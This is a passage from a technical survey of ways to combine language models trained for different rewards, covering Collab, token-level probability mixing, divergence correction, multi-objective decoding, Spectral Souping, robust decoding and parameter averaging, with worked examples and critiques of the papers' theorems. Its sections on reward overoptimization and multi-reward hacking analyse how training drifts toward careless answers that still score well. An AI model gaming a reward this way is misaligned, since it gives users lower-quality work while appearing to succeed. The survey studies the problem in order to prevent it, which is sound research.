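*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that comes close to GPI for language models. At each position in the text, it combines existing models without further training, using a target reward that may differ from the rewards those models were trained on.

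1. Each model π_j proposes ten candidate tokens.
2. For each candidate z, Collab estimates Q_j(s, z), the expected target reward if model j writes the rest of the response.
3. It subtracts a penalty for how far model j's next-token probabilities are from the reference model's: J_j(s, z) = Q_j(s, z) − α · KL(π_j(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s)).
4. It adds the candidate with the highest J to the text, and all the models continue from there.

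Ideally, Q would account for later switches between models. Calculating that is infeasible, so Chakraborty and colleagues assume that model j continues alone, which they call a "crude proxy". GPI uses the same assumption, and it is enough to prove a lower bound on performance. If α = 0, the values are exact, and every token is a candidate, then Collab is GPI, and the 2016 theorem guarantees that it scores at least as well as each model.

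The Collab experiments used α = 1, and the divergence penalty can break this guarantee. Suppose the next token determines the outcome, and model 1's best candidate has a value of 0.6 and model 2's has a value of 0.9. If model 1 matches the reference model and model 2 diverges from it by 0.5, the scores J are 0.6 and 0.4. Collab picks model 1's token, although model 2 alone would have earned a higher reward.

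The paper's own theorem is a gap bound:

gap ≤ min_j [ δ_j + α · KL(π_j ‖ π_ref) ] + β · KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_ref)

Here δ_j is the largest difference between the target reward and the reward behind model j. The first KL term concerns the next token, and the last compares whole responses from the best policy and the reference model. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement over the best component, although Chakraborty and colleagues interpret it that way. If one component is already optimal for the target reward, δ_j = 0, but the theorem still permits the combination to do worse than that component by as much as both KL terms. If the best policy diverges from the reference model by 0.05 per token over 200 tokens, the divergence over the whole response is 10, and with β = 0.1 the permitted loss is at least 1.

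The proof also assumes that the combined policy's penalised value is at least that of every component. This fails for a single component that is identical to the reference model and has two equally likely tokens with equal rewards. The component has no penalty, but Collab always picks the same token, so its divergence is log 2 (about 0.69) and its penalised value is lower. The proof uses δ_j twice, while the theorem counts it once. In the "Wait" and "Go" example, the loss is 0.98 and δ is 0.5, so the stated bound is false when α and β are small. In practice nobody could calculate the bound, because the rewards behind published models are generally unknown.

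The test results are stronger than the theory. Chakraborty and colleagues tested Collab in seven set-ups, four with general questions and conversations and three with prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each combined two open models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters. Collab earned more reward than either model alone using the best earlier decoding method, and more than picking the best of several complete responses. The largest improvement was a factor of 1.56. Switching between two similar models worked poorly, while adding dissimilar models increased the reward.

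A factor of 1.56 is hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Scores of 5 and 6 have a ratio of 1.2, but subtracting 4 from both makes the ratio 2. The paper's charts rescale rewards this way, setting the lowest reward to 0 and Collab's average to 1. The paper also evaluated Collab with the same reward that Collab used to select tokens.

GPT-4 provided a more independent check by rating responses to 300 prompts. Collab won or tied between 50% and 74% of the time across 21 comparisons, and more than 60% of the time in 15 of them. These figures include ties, so two equally good methods that tied on 20% of prompts would each score 60%. The results still favour Collab overall, but its advantage in some comparisons is small or absent. In the weakest comparison, against a method that picks the best complete response, Collab lost half the time.

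### When a higher score stops helping

All these proofs concern the reward model's score. If that score differs from what the user wants by at most e for any response, a floor that a component's score sets on the combination's score also holds for real quality, but lowered by 2e, because the combination may be overrated by e and the component underrated by e. This loss occurs once per response, not once per token, but e is the maximum error, and choosing high-scoring responses tends to select those with large errors. For example, suppose 100 responses are all worth 0.5, but 99 score 0.5 and one scores 0.9. The average error is 0.004, but a method that picks the highest score always picks the response with an error of 0.4.

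Quality usually rises with the reward model's score at first, then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by training against one reward model and checking the results with another that stood in for human judgement. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation than smaller ones, but their real reward peaked at a similar KL divergence from the starting model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists three other possible patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. It also notes that a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

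With several reward models, the turning point depends on the combination. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this. It trained GPT-2, a small model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the intent matched, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human ratings, the researchers used an average of other measures of language quality and diversity.

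When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on either reward alone, quality peaked and then fell. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards, and estimated that it peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate peaks, though no training run had reached that point. They also note that the best weighting depends on how long training lasts. A developer who has found a safe stopping point for each reward therefore can't assume that the same scores are safe when the rewards are combined.

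To fix this, they replaced fixed weights with constraints, so that training raises each reward only to its estimated turning point. Finding those points requires some direct measurements of quality. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also relies on such measurements, using a small calibration set to choose the weights for combining models. In some cases no finite weights are best, because quality keeps rising as the weights grow and the output becomes more deterministic.

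*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a combination of rewards can fail even when each reward is accurate. It traces this to fixed weighted sums, which can give very different responses the same total. At equal weights, scores of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same total, and training may settle on whichever kind of response is easier to produce.

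Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse the case where one reward is much easier to earn than another. In their model, a careful answer is correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ and short with probability η, while a careless answer is always short and is correct with probability η. If η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and both rewards count equally, the careful answer earns 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01 on average and the careless one earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. They prove that, in an idealised version of a common training algorithm, the policy ends up always choosing the careless answer, whatever it preferred at the start.

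If brevity has a weight v relative to correctness, the careless answer earns (1 − η)(v − ρ) more than the careful one, so it scores higher whenever v is above ρ. A brevity weight of 0.5 would be safe for a model with ρ = 0.9 but not for a weaker one with ρ = 0.3. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. The formula doesn't explain why a lower weight only delayed the collapse in their experiments.

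The effect was large in mathematics training with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When the reward was the sum of correctness and brevity, the model solved 22% of problems within four attempts. When brevity counted only for correct answers, it solved 58%, and its responses were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. The second reward is not a weighted sum of correctness and brevity, so successor features for those two goals can't represent it. Adding "correct and short" as a third feature makes the reward linear in the features, but the developer has to add it before learning the stored values.

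## Mixing next-token probabilities

Mixing uses only the next-token probabilities that every language model computes, so it doesn't need the action values that GPI requires and language models don't supply. If the components were trained with a KL penalty, their probabilities of whole responses can be blended with an exact formula. But models write one token at a time, and the same formula is generally wrong when applied to each token.

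### Exact for whole responses

Suppose that component i is the best policy for reward R_i under a KL penalty of strength β. Its probability for a response y is then π_ref(y) · exp(R_i(y)/β) / Z_i. Raise each component's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i) = π_ref(y)^(Σ w_i) · exp( Σ_i w_i R_i(y) / β ) / Π_i Z_i^(w_i)

If the weights sum to one, the first factor is π_ref(y). The denominator is the same for every response, so the weighted geometric mean of the components, rescaled to sum to one, is exactly the best policy for the weighted reward under the same penalty. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this and similar formulas for other penalties. For example, if training swaps the two models in the KL divergence, its rule for combining the components becomes a weighted harmonic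 mean.

The developer doesn't need the reward models, because the components' probabilities contain the necessary information. The components must share a reference model. If component i had its own penalty strength β_i, its exponent becomes w_i β_i/β, and the reference model's exponent is one minus the sum of the components' exponents.

A geometric mean favours responses that every component gives a fairly high probability. If one component gives a response a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is about 0.25 but the geometric mean is about 0.02.

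### Why the same formula fails for tokens

Nobody can list every response to rescale the probabilities, so in practice developers take the geometric mean for each next token and rescale it at once. To see what this changes, define the value of a prefix s (the text so far) for component i as

V_i(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(R_i(y)/β) | s ]

where the reference model writes the rest of y. This is the best penalised score that anyone can expect from s onward under reward i. Component i chooses its next token a with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) · exp(V_i(s, a)/β). The geometric mean of the components therefore scores each token by Σ w_i V_i(s, a), the weighted average of the components' values. The exact policy uses V_w(s, a), the value under the mixed reward, and the two are related by

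V_w(s) ≤ Σ_i w_i V_i(s)

This follows from applying Hölder's inequality to exp(R_i/β) and taking logarithms. By that inequality, the average of a product of powers is at most the product of the averages raised to those powers, when the exponents are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal if the components' rewards differ only by constants over all continuations of s. Otherwise token mixing overestimates the prefix's value, because each component's value is computed as if the rest of the response will suit that component.

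In a small example with β = 1, the first choice is between c and d, and choosing c leads to a second choice between two endings. The reference model gives the options equal probability at each choice.

| Response | Begins with | Reward for goal 1 | Reward for goal 2 | Reward at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | c | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| y2 | c | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| y3 | d | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under the mixed reward, c is worth 2 and d is worth 2.5, so the exact policy takes c with probability e² / (e² + e^2.5), or 38%. Each component instead values c based on its own next step, which is almost always y1 for the first component and y2 for the second. Both values are log((e⁴ + 1)/2) = 3.33, so both components take c 70% of the time, and so does the mixture. After c, the mixture picks y1 or y2 at random.

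In this example, token mixing earns an average reward of 2.15 at equal weights, or 2.07 after the KL penalty, which is worse than the untrained reference model's 2.25. The error can be far larger. With β = 0.2 and rewards of (3, 3) for y3, the exact policy takes c less than 1% of the time, while token mixing takes it 99% of the time.

The problem is detectable from the components' probabilities. After c, the first component gives y1 and y2 probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018, and the second gives them the reverse. The geometric means are 0.133 each and sum to only 0.27, whereas after d they sum to 1. Rescaling at every token discards these sums. If we instead multiply each prefix's probability by its sum, the scores are 0.695 × 0.27 = 0.185 for c and 0.305 × 1 = 0.305 for d, which gives c the correct probability of 38%.

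The difference also appears with real text. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gave a language model two prompts with overlapping plausible completions and multiplied the resulting probabilities, either for whole completions or token by token. Over 200 completions, the whole-completion product correlated at 0.96 with the joint constraint it was meant to express, while the token-by-token product correlated at 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bland completions such as "a great guy" scored well at every token although they were improbable under the whole-completion product.

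The paper's remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that generates many partial texts in parallel, drops those with low weights and copies those with high ones. In the example above, texts that begin with c would lose weight as soon as the components' probabilities for the ending diverged. The method approximates the exact mixture but requires generating many texts to produce one.

### Correcting the overestimate

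Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, had already worked out this error for robots. Their agents earn a bonus for entropy (randomness) instead of paying a KL penalty, which is equivalent to having a uniform reference model. An earlier method averaged the action values of two components. Hunt and colleagues call this "compositional optimism" because it assumes that the agent can achieve both components' best returns at once. They prove that the exact value for weights b and 1 − b is

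Q_b(s, a) = b Q₁(s, a) + (1 − b) Q₂(s, a) − C_b(s, a)

For text, the correction C_b for a prefix s satisfies

C_b(s) = −β log Σ_a π₁(a | s)^b · π₂(a | s)^(1−b) · exp( −C_b(s, a)/β )

with a correction of zero for finished responses. In the example, C(c) = −log 0.27 = 1.33, which is exactly the overestimate, since 3.33 − 1.33 = 2. With only one choice left, the correction is β(1 − b) times the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Over longer texts it accumulates future disagreements. Hunt and colleagues extend the theorem to any number of components.

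Tests of the correction used tasks much like the example, with rewards of (1, 0) in one place, (0, 1) in another and (0.75, 0.75) in a third. At equal weights, the third place is best. A simulated point moving in two dimensions reached it with the correction, but not with GPI or with averaged values. The same happened with a jointed arm. With a four-legged walker, GPI also usually found the best place, while averaging still failed.

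In simpler grid tasks, GPI and averaging had opposite weaknesses. When one goal rewarded going left and the other going right, GPI did well and averaging failed to commit to either. When the goals were left and up, averaging did well because one diagonal route served both, but GPI didn't consistently take that route.

The correction depends on b, so the agent has to learn it for every weighting, which becomes harder with more than two components. Hunt and colleagues also tried learning it only at b = 0.5 and multiplying by 4b(1 − b), a rule they derived for bell-shaped policies of equal width. In the two-token example at b = 0.7, this rule gives 1.11, while the true correction is 1.03. The shortcut worked almost as well as the full correction on most of their tasks. Small errors in a learned correction could add up over hundreds of tokens, as they could with a learned action value.

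Hunt and colleagues also prove a floor guarantee that includes the entropy bonus. Their version of GPI is softened: it gives every action some probability, and more to actions with higher values. The proof also works for a KL penalty, with the rule

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp( max_i Q_i(s, a) / β )

where Q_i is component i's expected weighted reward minus its own future penalties. This policy's penalised score is at least that of every component. For components that are optimal under the penalty, it also completes the gap bound that plain GPI could not provide in the previous section: the softened policy is within 2 · min_j δ_j of the best penalised score, where δ_j is the largest change in a response's reward between weighting j and the new one.

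Here are the results for the two-token example at equal weights.

| Policy | How often it takes c | Average reward | Average reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Either component | 70% | 2.15 | 1.65 |
| Token mixing | 70% | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Softened GPI over both components | 25% | 2.38 | 2.24 |
| Exact policy | 38% | 2.31 | 2.28 |

Softened GPI takes c too rarely because it values c as if one component will generate the ending and incur a penalty for its strong preference. If the developer adds the reference model to the library, c gets its correct value of 2 and softened GPI becomes exact in this example. But unlike token mixing, it requires action values.

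### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues apply the geometric mean token by token in a method called multi-objective decoding. At each position it chooses the token with the highest value of

Π_i π_i(token | text so far)^(w_i)

This is the same as taking a weighted sum of the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The models can differ in size and architecture but must share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The developer has to run all of them at once.

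The rule picks a single response instead of sampling, so Shi and colleagues prove a different kind of optimality for it. They show that if a whole response has the highest geometric mean, no other response with at least as high a reward is more likely under the reference model.

This guarantee can fail when tokens are chosen greedily, one at a time. In the two-token example, the greedy rule takes c and ends with y1 or y2, while y3 is more rewarding and twice as likely under the reference model. A search that kept both c and d open would find y3, because its geometric mean is 0.30 and the others are 0.09. The algorithm allows such a search, but the experiments followed only one candidate text at a time. Shi and colleagues say early in the paper that greedy search reduces performance only slightly, and acknowledge in their conclusion that working at the token level may degrade it.

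Their main error bound allows for imperfect components. Let L be the largest error in any component's log-probability for any response, compared with the component that ideal training would have produced. Let C be an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference model to each component, both actual and ideal. The mixture's penalised score is then at most

2 · exp(C) · L

below the best possible, in units of reward divided by β. With C = 1 and L = 0.1, this is 0.54. However, L and C both refer to whole responses and can grow with length. If each of 200 tokens contributes 0.01 to both, then C = L = 2 and the bound is about 30. At 0.05 per token it is about 440,000.

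The bound also applies only to the whole-response mixture. In the two-token example, the components are perfect, so L = 0 and the bound is zero, but token mixing still falls 0.21 short of the best penalised score. This loss comes from differences between the components, so no bound that depends only on their quality can cover it.

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B for separate goals and compared mixing with parameter averaging and with retraining for each weighting. On a summary task, where the goals were quality and faithfulness, mixing generally gave better trade-offs than either alternative. On an assistant task, it beat averaging for every pair of goals but did worse than retraining when the goals were harmlessness and humour.

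With three goals at equal weights, mixing scored 12.8% higher than averaging. The scores of the single-goal models put this in perspective.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Mixed probabilities | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
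| Averaged parameters | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The humour model alone has a much higher average than the mixture. Shi and colleagues tested ten weightings that involved all three goals, and the best single model scored higher than both mixing and averaging at every one. Mixing beat averaging at seven of the ten and lost at the other three, where helpfulness had the largest weight or tied for it.

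Token mixing therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum reward. This doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns reward minus the KL penalty. At equal weights, each goal has only a third of the influence on the mixture that it has on its own component, and some of the goals' effects cancel, so the mixture can stay closer to the reference model. The lower penalty might make up for the lost reward, but the experiments can't settle this because Shi and colleagues didn't measure the mixture's divergence. They argue that a greedy rule has no sampling distribution to measure. A user who values the three scores equally would have done better to choose one component. A user who wants no score below zero would prefer the mixture, but that preference isn't a weighted sum of the scores.

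Shi and colleagues also tested mixing with imperfect components, which they produced by stopping training early. They trained Mistral-7B models for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity with each of four kinds of penalty, and mixed them at equal weights. The mixture's average score across the three objectives was higher than the best component's for two of the penalties and lower for the other two.

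### What the components cannot reveal

The penalty is necessary for a more basic reason, which Shi and colleagues illustrate with four possible outputs and no penalty at all.

| Output | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| y2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| One of y3 and y4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The other one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the good compromise is y3 or y4, the best policy for goal 1 always chooses y1 and the best policy for goal 2 always chooses y2. A method that uses only these component policies therefore receives the same input in both cases and has no basis for choosing between y3 and y4. Guessing yields at most 0.25 on average, when 0.5 is possible.

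Shi and colleagues' general theorem covers every penalty that lets the best policy give some outputs a probability of exactly zero. For any such penalty and any method that uses only the reference model, the components and the weights, there is a problem on which the method falls short by an arbitrarily large amount. Mixing and parameter averaging are both such methods. Shi and colleagues also prove that parameter averaging can miss the best policy even when the penalty is suitable.

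A KL penalty avoids the problem because it never reduces a probability to zero. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, each component gives the good compromise e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the probability of the worthless output. This ratio makes it possible to identify the compromise when mixing the components.

The ratio is harder to learn when the penalty is weak. With β = 0.05, component 1 gives the compromise about 1/22,000 of the probability it gives y1, and the worthless output about 1/500,000,000. Sampling during training would almost never produce either output, so the component has little chance to learn their ratio correctly. The error L in the bound therefore has to cover every response, including those that a component almost never produces, because the mixture may depend on them.

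The impossibility result doesn't apply to successor features, even without a penalty, because they store feature totals for actions that a policy doesn't take. In the four-output example, ψ is (0.5, 0.5) for the compromise and (0, 0) for the worthless output, so GPI chooses the compromise. But the agent must have observed all the features for such actions during training, or have some other way to predict them. Neither mixing nor the correction by Hunt and colleagues requires this.

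### Fitting the mixture to a user

Multi-objective decoding uses the user's value weighting as the mixing exponents, and the two-token example shows that these can be the wrong exponents. Spectral Souping, the method of Chow and colleagues at Google, treats the exponents as unknowns and fits them to the user's choices between responses. Its policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp( Σ_k λ_k Q_k(s, a) / β′ )

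where Q_k is the best action value for goal k, including the KL penalty, and β′ controls the strength of the mixture. The numbers λ_k can be negative. Fitting them is a logistic regression with one unknown per component, which takes far less computation than training a model.

In the two-token example, this freedom is enough to recover the exact policy for someone who values both goals equally. Setting both λ to −0.30, with β′ = 1, makes c less attractive than d by 0.5 and leaves y1 and y2 equally likely. Non-negative weights can't do this, because both components favor c over d.

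The theory behind the method rests on two assumptions. The first, discussed in the previous section, is that what happens next depends only on the most recent L steps, which may not hold in long conversations. The second is that any reward is a linear function of the reference model's internal features.

Chow and colleagues justify the linear assumption by the richness of a language model's features. The assumption is far too strong if it covers every reward, because linear functions of d features can match arbitrary rewards on at most d different texts. A model has at most thousands of features, and there are vastly more possible texts than that. A weaker version that covers only the rewards that matter to users is more believable, because reward models commonly compute their score as a linear function of a language model's features.

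But the weaker version doesn't support the paper's main lemma, that the best action value is also linear in the same features. Suppose there is one feature, with value t, and two equally likely continuations with rewards t and −t. With β = 1, the value of the prefix is log((e^t + e^(−t))/2), which is 0 at t = 0 and 0.43 at both t = 1 and t = −1. No straight line fits these three points. The proof gets around this by representing all possible continuations with a single vector, which amounts to assuming that a sum of exponentials is itself an exponential.

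If we accept the lemma, Chow and colleagues prove that the mixture's shortfall from a custom-trained model is at most the sum of three terms:

- A logit error, which measures how well a combination of the components' value vectors matches the vector for the user's own reward. It vanishes if the components cover all the directions that users need and the fit is right.
- A reward error, which measures the difference between the user's weights w_k and the relative sizes of the fitted numbers, |λ_k| / Σ|λ_k|. A factor that adds up the sizes of the features over all tokens multiplies this difference, so the term can grow with the length of the response.
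- A penalty for every negative λ_k.

The paper's introduction claims performance arbitrarily close to that of a custom-trained model, but the paper later acknowledges that the bound "does not go to zero" when the first term does. Setting λ equal to w removes the second and third terms but leaves the logit error, which includes the overestimate from Hölder's inequality. In the two-token example, the exact policy needs negative numbers, so the bound stays above zero even though the real loss is zero.

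The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. Chow and colleagues tested the mixture on three tasks, using small Gemma 3 models and simulated users, and compared it with a model trained specifically for each user.

| Task | Components | Share of the custom-trained model's performance | Performance drops sharply below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering general prompts | 30 | 83% | 7 components |
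| Writing prompts for an image generator | 32 | 88% | 5 components |
| Sleep coaching | 15 | 72% | 13 components |

The mixture also outperformed parameter averaging and two other methods that adjust probabilities during generation, one of them based on successor features. Chow and colleagues say these results confirm their bound, but they don't report its value for any task. The tested models also had trainable adapters in all the intermediate layers, whereas the lemma concerns features at the output.

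The general prompts came with ratings on four attributes, and the 30 components were trained for different weightings of them. If the users' preferences had been weighted sums of these attributes and mixing had been exact, four suitable components would have been enough. More were needed, but the test users were public reward models with preferences of their own, so it isn't clear which of the two conditions failed. In sleep coaching, removing only three of the 15 components sharply reduced performance. Mixing also achieved its lowest share of custom-trained performance on that task, so more components might have helped.

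### Guarding against the worst weighting

Sometimes a developer doesn't know the user's weighting at all. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case that chooses text that does well under the worst weighting. The total reward is linear in the weights, so the worst weighting on the simplex always puts all the weight on the goal with the lowest expected score, and protecting against it means raising the lowest score.

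Their method mixes values instead of component policies. For each goal g, a trained network predicts V_g(s, z), the expected final score if the model writes a block of text z after s and the reference model then finishes the response. These values are successor features of the reference model, so their weighted average is exact, with no overestimate to correct. In the two-token example, c is worth (2, 2) and d is worth (2.5, 2.5), so d correctly ranks above c at equal weights. The values may still be too low, because a policy better than the reference model could finish the response.

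At each step the method solves a game between the policy, which maximises the weighted value minus a KL penalty, and an opponent who chooses the weights. For fixed weights the best policy has the usual exponential form. Substituting it back leaves a convex problem with one unknown per goal:

minimise over w: log E_ref[ exp( Σ_g w_g V_g(s, z) / β ) ]

Son and colleagues prove that the solution and its matching policy form an equilibrium, so neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. When the opponent puts weight on several goals, the equilibrium policy gives those goals equal expected scores. A weak KL penalty concentrates the weights on fewer goals.

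The practical version samples 16 blocks of 16 tokens, estimates the worst weights from these samples, and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. This weakens the protection, because the equilibrium policy protects averages over many random choices, which a single chosen block doesn't reproduce. Suppose three equally likely blocks have values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for two goals. The weights are equal by symmetry, so the method keeps one of the first two blocks, which have a weighted value of 0.5, over the third, which has 0.4. One goal then has an expected score of 0, although the third block would have given both goals 0.4.

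The weights also change from block to block, so GPI's lower bound doesn't apply, because its proof requires the same reward throughout the response. The lowest score depends on the reward models' arbitrary zero points, so adding a constant to one model's scores can change which goal counts as the worst.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, using prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the reference model's two scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, the robust method won 59.1% of the time, and the same decoding method with fixed equal weights won 57.6%. With about 1,000 prompts, each rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is weak evidence of an advantage. The differences were larger when reward models scored the responses, with win rates up to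 20% higher than the baselines. Multi-objective decoding and parameter averaging had lower worst-case rewards than decoding with equal weights at every weighting tested.

Generating text this way took about ten times as long as ordinary generation, and almost all of that time was spent sampling and scoring the blocks. A model trained to imitate the robust method's responses avoided this slowdown and won 57.9% of the time. On a dataset with up to ten goals, the robust method still outperformed equal weights, but the worst-case reward of both fell as the number of goals increased.

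## Averaging parameters and conditioning on the weighting

Mixing probabilities requires running every component at once. To run only one network, a developer can instead average the components' parameters or train a network that takes the weighting as an input. Neither method has a floor guarantee. Averaging depends on a hypothesis about how networks behave when their parameters lie between those of the fine-tuned networks, and conditioning depends on the network having learned to generalise across weightings.

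### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed the standard form of averaging in *Rewarded soups*. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the same starting model for each goal. If θ_i is the full list of parameters of the copy trained for goal i, the combined model has parameters

λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

with non-negative coefficients λ that sum to one. The simplest choice is λ = w. The developer can also try several λ on validation prompts and keep the one with the highest weighted reward. A new weighting requires no training, and the result takes no more computation to run than a single component.

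There's no obvious reason why this should work. A neural network is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging two networks trained from different random starts usually produces a useless one. Networks fine-tuned from a shared start stay close together, and Rame and colleagues' first working hypothesis is that their averages then perform at least as well as a straight line between them. For every goal k,

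R_k(Σ_i λ_iθ_i) ≥ Σ_i λ_i R_k(θ_i)

where R_k is the average score on goal k. Their second hypothesis is much stronger: the averages include an optimal model for every weighting.

The first hypothesis is weaker than a floor, which would require the averaged model to at least match the best component. Its right-hand side is what a developer would get on average by picking component i with probability λ_i for each prompt, which requires neither averaging parameters nor assuming the hypothesis.

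Even this weaker guarantee can fail. In the three-goal results of Shi and colleagues in the previous section, the policy with equally averaged parameters scored 0.22 for harmlessness and 0.46 for humour, below the components' mean scores of 0.31 and 0.60. It scored above the mean on helpfulness, but its overall score of 0.39 was slightly below the 0.41 expected from choosing a component at random.

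### What the quadratic case proves

Rame and colleagues prove optimality in a simplified case, where each score falls with the squared distance from the parameters that are best for it:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖²

The number η_i sets how sharply goal i's score falls. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero shows that the best parameters are an average of the components, with λ_i proportional to w_i η_i. The second hypothesis therefore holds here, but λ = w is the right choice only if all the η_i are equal.

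Suppose two components are a distance of 1 apart, with η₁ = 1 and η₂ = 4, and the user weights both goals equally. The table gives the weighted shortfall from a model that is perfect on both goals.

| Parameters | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Component 1 alone | 2.0 |
| Component 2 alone | 0.5 |
| Average with λ = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.625 |
| Average with λ = (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 |

The plain average is worse than component 2, so setting λ = w doesn't guarantee a floor even where the theory holds. Trying several λ on validation prompts avoids this problem, as long as the candidates include the components themselves and the validation scores are accurate.

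In a real network, a goal may be sensitive to some parameters and hardly affected by others. Rame and colleagues extend the analysis to two goals whose scores fall at a different rate for each parameter. Let M be the largest ratio between the two goals' rates for any one parameter, and suppose that each component scores Δ below the other on the other's goal. At equal weights, the best average then falls short of the best possible parameters by at most

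Δ · (M − 1)² / ( 4(M − 1)² + 16M )

This bound is about 3% of Δ for M = 2, 17% for M = 10, and never more than 25%. It applies to the best λ and assumes that training found the exact optimum for each goal. It also treats the scores as quadratic, which is reasonable only near the components. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that strongly conflicting goals are likely to have a larger M and to push the components further apart, so both the bound and the approximation get worse.

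### What averaging approximates

If two networks are close enough for their outputs to be almost linear in the parameters between them, averaging their parameters is nearly the same as averaging their outputs. The error grows with the square of the distance between their parameters. For a language model, the natural outputs to average are logits, and a weighted sum of logits is exactly the token mixing described in the previous section. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods are identical if the components differ only in a final linear layer.

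So when averaging works as intended, it also has token mixing's error. Moving the components closer together improves the approximation but does not remove this error.

### Experiments with averaged models

Rame and colleagues' main language experiments used LLaMA-7B with two reward models per task. They compared averaged models with models retrained for intermediate weightings, measuring the area between each method's set of scores and an ideal point. A smaller area is better. For news summaries scored on completeness and factuality, the area was 0.367 with averaging and 0.340 with retraining. For summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 with averaging and 1.186 with retraining. Averaging the models from two training runs therefore roughly matched retraining for each weighting. The averaged models also scored above the straight line between the two component models. This pattern held when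 the number of training steps was doubled.

Most of their other language tasks were milder tests. For technical questions, film reviews and the assistant task, the reward models all measured whether a response was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built. In image captioning, where the rewards were standard measures of overlap with human captions, averaging compared best with retraining when the two measures were similar. Retraining did better when one of them was METEOR, and optimising for METEOR lowered the other scores. Adding a third model, trained on an equal mixture of two rewards, also improved the averages in captioning, so the original averages had missed some of the best trade-offs.

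Fluent output can hide odd behaviour at intermediate coefficients. Rame and colleagues print summaries of one news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi for eleven values of λ. With λ between 0.5 and 0.8, the summaries say that the mobs arrested suspected vampires, although neither component model's summary mentions an arrest.

### The theorem against parameter averaging

Shi and colleagues proved that the second hypothesis is false in general under the usual KL penalty. Their counterexample has three possible responses and three goals. Goal i gives a reward of 1 to response i and 0 to the others. The reference model is uniform, and β = 1. The best policy for goal i therefore gives response i a logit of 1 and the others 0.

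A tiny two-layer network can represent each of these policies by setting one entry in each layer to 1, so that the product of the two entries is 1. Averaging multiplies goal i's entry by λ_i in both layers, so the averaged network gives response i a logit of λ_i². For the weighting (0, 1/3, 2/3), the best policy has logits t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some t. To match it, the λ_i would have to be the square roots of these logits, but those sum to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3) ≈ 1.39 and the λ_i must sum to 1, so no choice of λ gives the best policy.

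In this example, with λ = w, the averaged network's penalised score is only about 0.005 below the best, and rewards go up to 1. The theorem rules out a general proof that averaging is optimal, but it doesn't show that averaging usually performs badly.

A second construction by Shi and colleagues is more troubling. The attention layers in a language model multiply sets of numbers called queries and keys. Reversing the sign of both leaves every product unchanged, so the model behaves the same way. But averaging a query of 1 with a query of −1 gives 0. Shi and colleagues made this change in the last two layers of one of two fine-tuned T5-large models. Before the change, averaging performed about as well as mixing. Afterward, averaging performed noticeably worse, while mixing was unaffected.

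Fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to reverse signs like this. But the example rules out any guarantee for averaging that depends only on how the components behave, because two components that behave identically on every possible prompt can produce different averages. A proof would also need assumptions about the parameters.

Negative weights are even harder for parameter averaging. Shi and colleagues combined a model trained for helpfulness with one trained for harmlessness, using coefficients that summed to one, with a negative one for harmlessness. Once the harmlessness coefficient reached −2, the averaged model no longer produced meaningful text, and in one example it repeated a single word. Token mixing produced fluent responses even at −4.

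### Bone Soups

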